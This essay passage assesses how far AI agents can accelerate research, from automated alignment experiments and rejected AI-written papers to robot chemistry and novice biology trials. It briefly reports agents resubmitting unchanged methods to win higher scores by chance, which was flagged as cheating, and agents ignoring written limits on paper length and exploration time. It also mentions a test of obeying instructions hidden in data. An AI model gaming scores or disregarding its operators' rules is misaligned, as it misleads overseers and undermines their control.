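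Much of the human judgement went in before the agents started, when people chose the tests after reading about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each. When agents had only one test of whether a model obeys instructions hidden in its data, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. The same method closed 2.0% of the gap on one related test and −11.9% on another, where it made the model slightly worse, and the agents could not have seen this from their own score.

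Error correction was mostly automatic. Other agents checked every method's code before it ran, and a later check flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating. In most of those cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

In another experiment, which was closer to a company's real work, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to correct all ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best result scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. Again the agent had an automatic score to improve, and it could change only the training data.

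### Two open questions without a scoreboard

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 work that had no such score. They took the central questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. The first question was whether one can split a model's personality into separate traits and control each by changing the model's weights. The second was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model for tables of data becomes less accurate on new data.

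The researchers who wrote the papers gave the agents some background on each question, but no hints about promising approaches. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, rented graphics processors and access to the web. The researchers then reviewed the two resulting papers as they would conference submissions. They scored the first 2 out of 6 and the second 1 out of 6, and rejected both.

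They complained that the agents had chosen data and experiments poorly, drawn conclusions the evidence did not support and written almost unreadable prose. The second agent had tried a few warning signals from inside the model and, when those failed, concluded that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

The agents had no such trouble with the engineering. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Kirgis and colleagues recorded every human intervention and the reason for it. In the main runs, people intervened three times. They fixed a fault in the agents' software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. None of these interventions gave the agents knowledge about the research question.

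Poor judgement seems to explain more of the failure than missing information. The authors recognised the agents' first ideas as similar to their own early ones, so the agents did not start far behind. AI reviewers then raised many of the objections that the authors made later, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. The first agent planned to explore for about 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The second rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. Each finished with over half of its model budget unspent.

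However, the authors had spent months on these questions. They had started with ideas like the agents' and learned which ones led nowhere. With their notes, an agent might have avoided the same dead ends and appeared to have much better judgement. Kirgis and colleagues did not test this, so we can't tell how much of the authors' advantage came from general skill and how much from experience with these particular problems.

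The agents also disregarded written instructions. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, and both agents ignored rules on how long to explore. Kirgis and colleagues think such instructions faded as the software repeatedly compacted the agents' contexts. If so, a laboratory may have to remind an instance of its conventions several times during a long job, even if the instance understood them at the start.

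Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they had answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the project's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the design. The researchers repeated the second experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own software. That agent made better use of real data, but it used up its budget in just over two days and otherwise failed in similar ways.

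Opus 4.8 was the main model in both Chen's research and Kirgis's, so different weights can't explain why it did well in one and badly in the other. Chen's agents received a score showing whether an idea had worked, while Kirgis's had to judge that themselves. But Chen's agents also had a prepared survey and could build on each other's code, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the score. People outside the companies also don't know how much of the companies' research resembles each kind of work.

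### What a laboratory would have to record

A count of interventions would be much more informative if the laboratory recorded what each one supplied. The examples here are invented.

| What the person tells the agent | What this supplies | Would a skilled outsider have known? | How to need it less often |
|---|---|---|---|
| The March data have wrong labels, so use the April set | Local knowledge | No | Tell every copy |
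| Six examples are too few to rule this out | Judgement | Yes | Train a better model |
| The script is reading the wrong column | Error correction | Yes | Add an automatic check |
| This result looks too good, so run it again | Any of the three | Perhaps | Find out why it looked wrong |

The last row shows why the wording alone may not be enough. The laboratory would also need to record whether the information was in a file the agent could open, whether it was already in the agent's context, and whether people had told other instances the same thing. An agent that ignored a fact already in its context did not need more onboarding. If the same correction keeps recurring after the laboratory has shared it with every copy, the problem is probably not a lack of local knowledge.

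Experiments could separate the causes more reliably. A laboratory could have both long-serving staff and skilled newcomers supervise agents on similar tasks, mirroring METR's comparison of maintainers and contractors. If the agents do equally well under either group, the supervisors are contributing mostly general skill. A variant of Kirgis's experiment could test the same thing by giving some agents the authors' notes on failed attempts, but not the final answer, and comparing their papers with those of agents given only the question.

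Fewer interventions would not by themselves show that agents need less help. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that research whose quality is hard to judge may contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Such an error produces no intervention, so the task looks like one that the agent completed unaided. To estimate how often this happens, a laboratory would have to have experts thoroughly check a random sample of apparently trouble-free tasks.

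Anthropic should already have much of the data, since an automated monitor examines every action its agents take on the platform before they carry it out. It also plans to bring in evaluators from other organisations, who, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, will have access to internal systems and data comparable to that of employees. These evaluators could check the sample. Until they learn how the company works, they could also be the skilled newcomers in the comparison of supervisors.

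## Hands-on experimental skill

An agent that does AI research needs only a computer, so a company can start as many agents as it has chips to run. In a chemistry or biology laboratory, an agent also needs a person or robot to handle the samples, and copying the agent doesn't add either. People have to learn the work, and part of it is somatic knowledge, the kind held in the body. Robots take time to buy and install, and they have to fit each laboratory's equipment.

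Suppose 1,000 instances share five instruments, and each experiment occupies one instrument for eight hours. The laboratory can run 15 experiments a day, so each instance gets a turn about every 67 days. The instances would wait this long even if they knew the laboratory perfectly. Chemists often test many samples at once, and with 96 in each experiment the laboratory could test 1,440 a day, but only if all 96 samples in an experiment can be tested under the same conditions.

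### Twelve scientists at the bench

In *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people who do physical research what AI could do for them. The interviewees had 2 to 28 years' experience, in fields ranging from nuclear fusion to primate behaviour. Most took "AI" to mean ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, and used it mainly at their desks.

One participant's workplace had considered automating the placing of organoids, which are fragile clumps of laboratory-grown tissue, under a microscope, but decided that a person would be more efficient and reliable. He said that if a pipette falls on the floor, for example, a person puts down whatever she is holding, replaces the pipette and wonders whether her gloves are now contaminated too, and nobody has to plan for this. He added that some tasks come up only once, so it isn't worth training a machine to do them.

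That second reason is economic, like the reasons for not writing a guide that few people will read. A company that could run the same trained robot in a hundred laboratories might decide differently about the organoids, but not about a task that comes up only once.

A biochemist said that AI could draft parts of a protocol but could not plan a whole experiment. Her work takes her from cell culture to RNA extraction and then to another room, so to plan it she has to know where everything is and how long each step takes. This knowledge is specific to her lab, but most of it isn't physical skill. An AI could get much of it from a floor plan, an equipment list and the timings of a few past experiments, and her chatbot presumably had none of these.

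Tactile information is harder to supply. Hou and colleagues point out that even video would not capture how a fuel capsule for a fusion experiment feels when a physicist handles it with precision tools. Practice can also be too slow to be what Patel would call grindable. A neuroscientist described brain surgery on rats that takes eight hours or more, after months of training the animals, so one piece of bad advice from an AI could waste months of his work.

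Twelve people can't represent all of bench science. Most were early in their careers, they were probably more open to AI than their colleagues, and the researchers did not watch them work. Their accounts are good evidence of what bench work demands but weaker evidence of what a machine could learn, because most participants were judging AI by chatbots.

### Novices with an AI adviser

A laboratory without robots could still give every new recruit a copy of an AI adviser. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them five biology tasks. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading language models. Participants worked without a teacher for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

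Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without, and with so few successes the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. When they pooled the tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models could have lowered the success rate somewhat or more than doubled it. People with models tended to get further before failing.

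Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any other resource, including any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may convey this kind of skill better than text, which fits what Collins called ostensive knowledge. But some of the skill was easier to acquire than they had expected. On a cell-culture task that people usually learn from a mentor, 55% of the group without models and 69% of the group with models succeeded.

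The 39 sessions totalled 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work, and only nine of the 153 participants had completed the core sequence by the end. Having an AI adviser that everyone could consult at once did not turn novices into competent technicians in that time. A real laboratory would do better, because it would hire trained technicians and let them learn from colleagues. The models used also date from mid-2025 and are now well behind the best available. No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared, so the effect of a current model on a novice's ramp-up time is unknown.

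### Setting up a robot chemist

Automated laboratories have existed for decades, but most can do only the tasks they were built for. *Perspective on Utilizing Foundation Models for Laboratory Automation in Materials Research* (Hatakeyama-Sato, Nishida and colleagues, 2025) notes that such systems are often restricted to tasks like adjusting proportions within one fixed procedure. Procedures in basic research change frequently, which makes an expensive specialised system hard to justify. Researchers can make cheaper equipment themselves, but building and maintaining it takes up their time.

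AI agents could make setup much quicker. In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, to prepare robots for chemistry experiments. One platform, RoboChem-Flex, pumps chemicals through tubing under a lamp. The agent built a simulation of the platform and a model of its 28 fluid channels in about 90 minutes, using photographs, videos, the published description and the control software. After calibration, the fluid model could predict when liquid would reach a sensor to within 1.4 seconds, on trips of five to ten minutes.

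That is very fast for a newcomer, but people had already assembled the platform, and the 90 minutes did not include learning to run the chemistry, which the agent did under expert supervision. The agent could not determine from its cameras how far to lower a needle into a vial, so an operator had to help it find the right depth. Elsewhere, some devices failed without reporting an error, so the agent did not detect the failures.

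On other equipment, the agent learned to load samples into a liquid chromatograph, an instrument that separates and measures chemicals and was designed for human hands. The robot had to release a sprung catch, pull out a drawer and put down a plate of samples with an error of less than a millimetre. It needed sensors for force and twisting as well as cameras. With these sensors, it could do roughly what a person does by touch, such as stopping at first contact, shifting sideways and pushing again when the resistance fell.

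Once the agent had a reliable method, it saved it as an ordinary program, with checks and ways to recover from expected problems. The program runs without the model unless something unforeseen happens. Bai and colleagues did this because the model reasoned too slowly for the chemistry, but it also means any number of instances can use the saved skill. The system then ran a real experiment, making tiny semiconductor crystals in a 96-well plate, after people prepared the solutions and approved the plan. The researchers tested coordination between several workstations only in simulation.

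### Copying a procedure to another robot

If a robot's skill is a program, a laboratory with the same equipment should be able to copy it, which is the best answer to the claim that bench skill can't be copied. A robot has no feel for a job, so somebody has to specify its movements in numbers. *Quantitative control and recording of materials-synthesis processes using an automated experimentation platform* (2026) describes an automated synthesis of a porous material called ZIF-8, in which particle size depended strongly on how fast the robot dispensed the liquid. Chemists have tended to write only "added slowly". A student can learn how slow that is by watching, but a robot needs an exact speed, which every robot with the same dispenser can then use.

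The papers on the TEA laser left out details that its builders had not thought to mention. A robot's program has to specify every movement, whether or not anyone knows which ones matter. But it does not specify the humidity of the room or the purity of the chemicals, which can also matter.

*AI for Science in Space* (2026) describes the most direct test, in which Rauschen and colleagues transferred chemical programs across four hardware configurations in two laboratories. Differences in materials, drying and crystallisation still needed investigation, and people had to do some steps by hand. Running the same program on two machines doesn't guarantee the same physical process. Other projects had not yet attempted a transfer. In *Autonomous nanoparticle synthesis by design* (2025), for example, the researchers repeated a synthesis on their own robot and left the transfer to different hardware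 for later.

A general model might be able to adapt a skill to a new robot instead of copying it exactly. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested the model on eight robot configurations, including single arms, dexterous hands and a humanoid. The model could operate many kinds of robot and was good at picking objects up from a table, but it struggled with soft objects and precise contact, which are common in laboratory work. With one pair of robotic hands, it failed all three attempts to grasp an object, then succeeded in three out of three after a person wrote some basic grasping routines for it.

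On another robot the model needed less help. Before moving anything, it read the manufacturer's documentation, checked the sensors and controllers, and wrote a guide to the robot. Every later session started from that guide, much as Aschenbrenner imagines onboarding one AI worker and copying it. Experience can carry over as well. In *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra* (2026), a record of one earlier attempt made the model faster from nine new starting positions, 10 to 100 centimetres from the original. But moving a robot by a metre is a much easier change than replacing it with a different one.

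Practice is also harder on real robots than in simulation. On one simulated test, allowing ten times as many steps roughly tripled the success rate, because the model could detect its mistakes and try again. A real robot that drops the only sample can't try again. The simulator also paused while the model was computing. The standard tasks involved at most 76 seconds of robot movement but an average of 55 minutes of computation, and a real chemical reaction would continue during that time.

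### What each new laboratory still has to check

Copying a procedure saves less time when each laboratory has to do more checking. Suppose it takes *D* hours to develop a procedure and *V* hours to check it in each further laboratory. *M* laboratories then need *D* + (*M* − 1)*V* hours in total, instead of *MD* if each develops its own. With *D* = 200 and *V* = 20, ten laboratories need 380 hours instead of 2,000. If their equipment differs so much that *V* is 150, they need 1,550.

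Standard equipment keeps *V* small, but Hatakeyama-Sato and colleagues doubt that it can cover all experimental research. Manufacturers use proprietary standards to keep their customers, and new techniques often begin on one-off devices. Scientists also keep changing their procedures. Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) built *BenchBench-Protocol*, a test for language models, from 149 changes that scientists made to published protocols during real work. A laboratory may have to repeat its checks after each change, and a research surge would probably bring many changes.

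Laboratory robots also need people to step in when something goes wrong. Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* that robot arms often follow fixed programs that depend on every object being in exactly the right place. They had people fix three staged faults (an interrupted transfer, a missing vial holder and a dropped vial) by steering the arm with a 3D mouse while watching through a camera. This was a small study of how to design the controls, but remote operation could let one expert look after several laboratories.

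The expert would still have to recognize a failing experiment. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) predicts that as automated laboratories spread, users will need hands-on experience even more, because it gives them a sense of how experiments go wrong. If so, a surge that replaces most bench workers with robots could run short of people with enough bench experience to supervise the robots.

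### Research with and without a bench

Much AI research is done entirely on computers, which avoids nearly all of this. A failed attempt wastes computing time rather than a rat that someone spent months training. Technicians still have to install and repair the chips, but the agents don't need to learn how.

Many other projects combine computer work with bench work. If bench work takes up a share *b* of a project's time, and AI copies do the rest *k* times as fast, the whole project runs 1/(*b* + (1 − *b*)/*k*) times as fast. With *b* = 0.4 and *k* = 10, the speedup is about 2.2 times. Adding more copies could never raise the speedup above 2.5 times, but a second set of robots that halved the bench time would raise it to 3.8 times.
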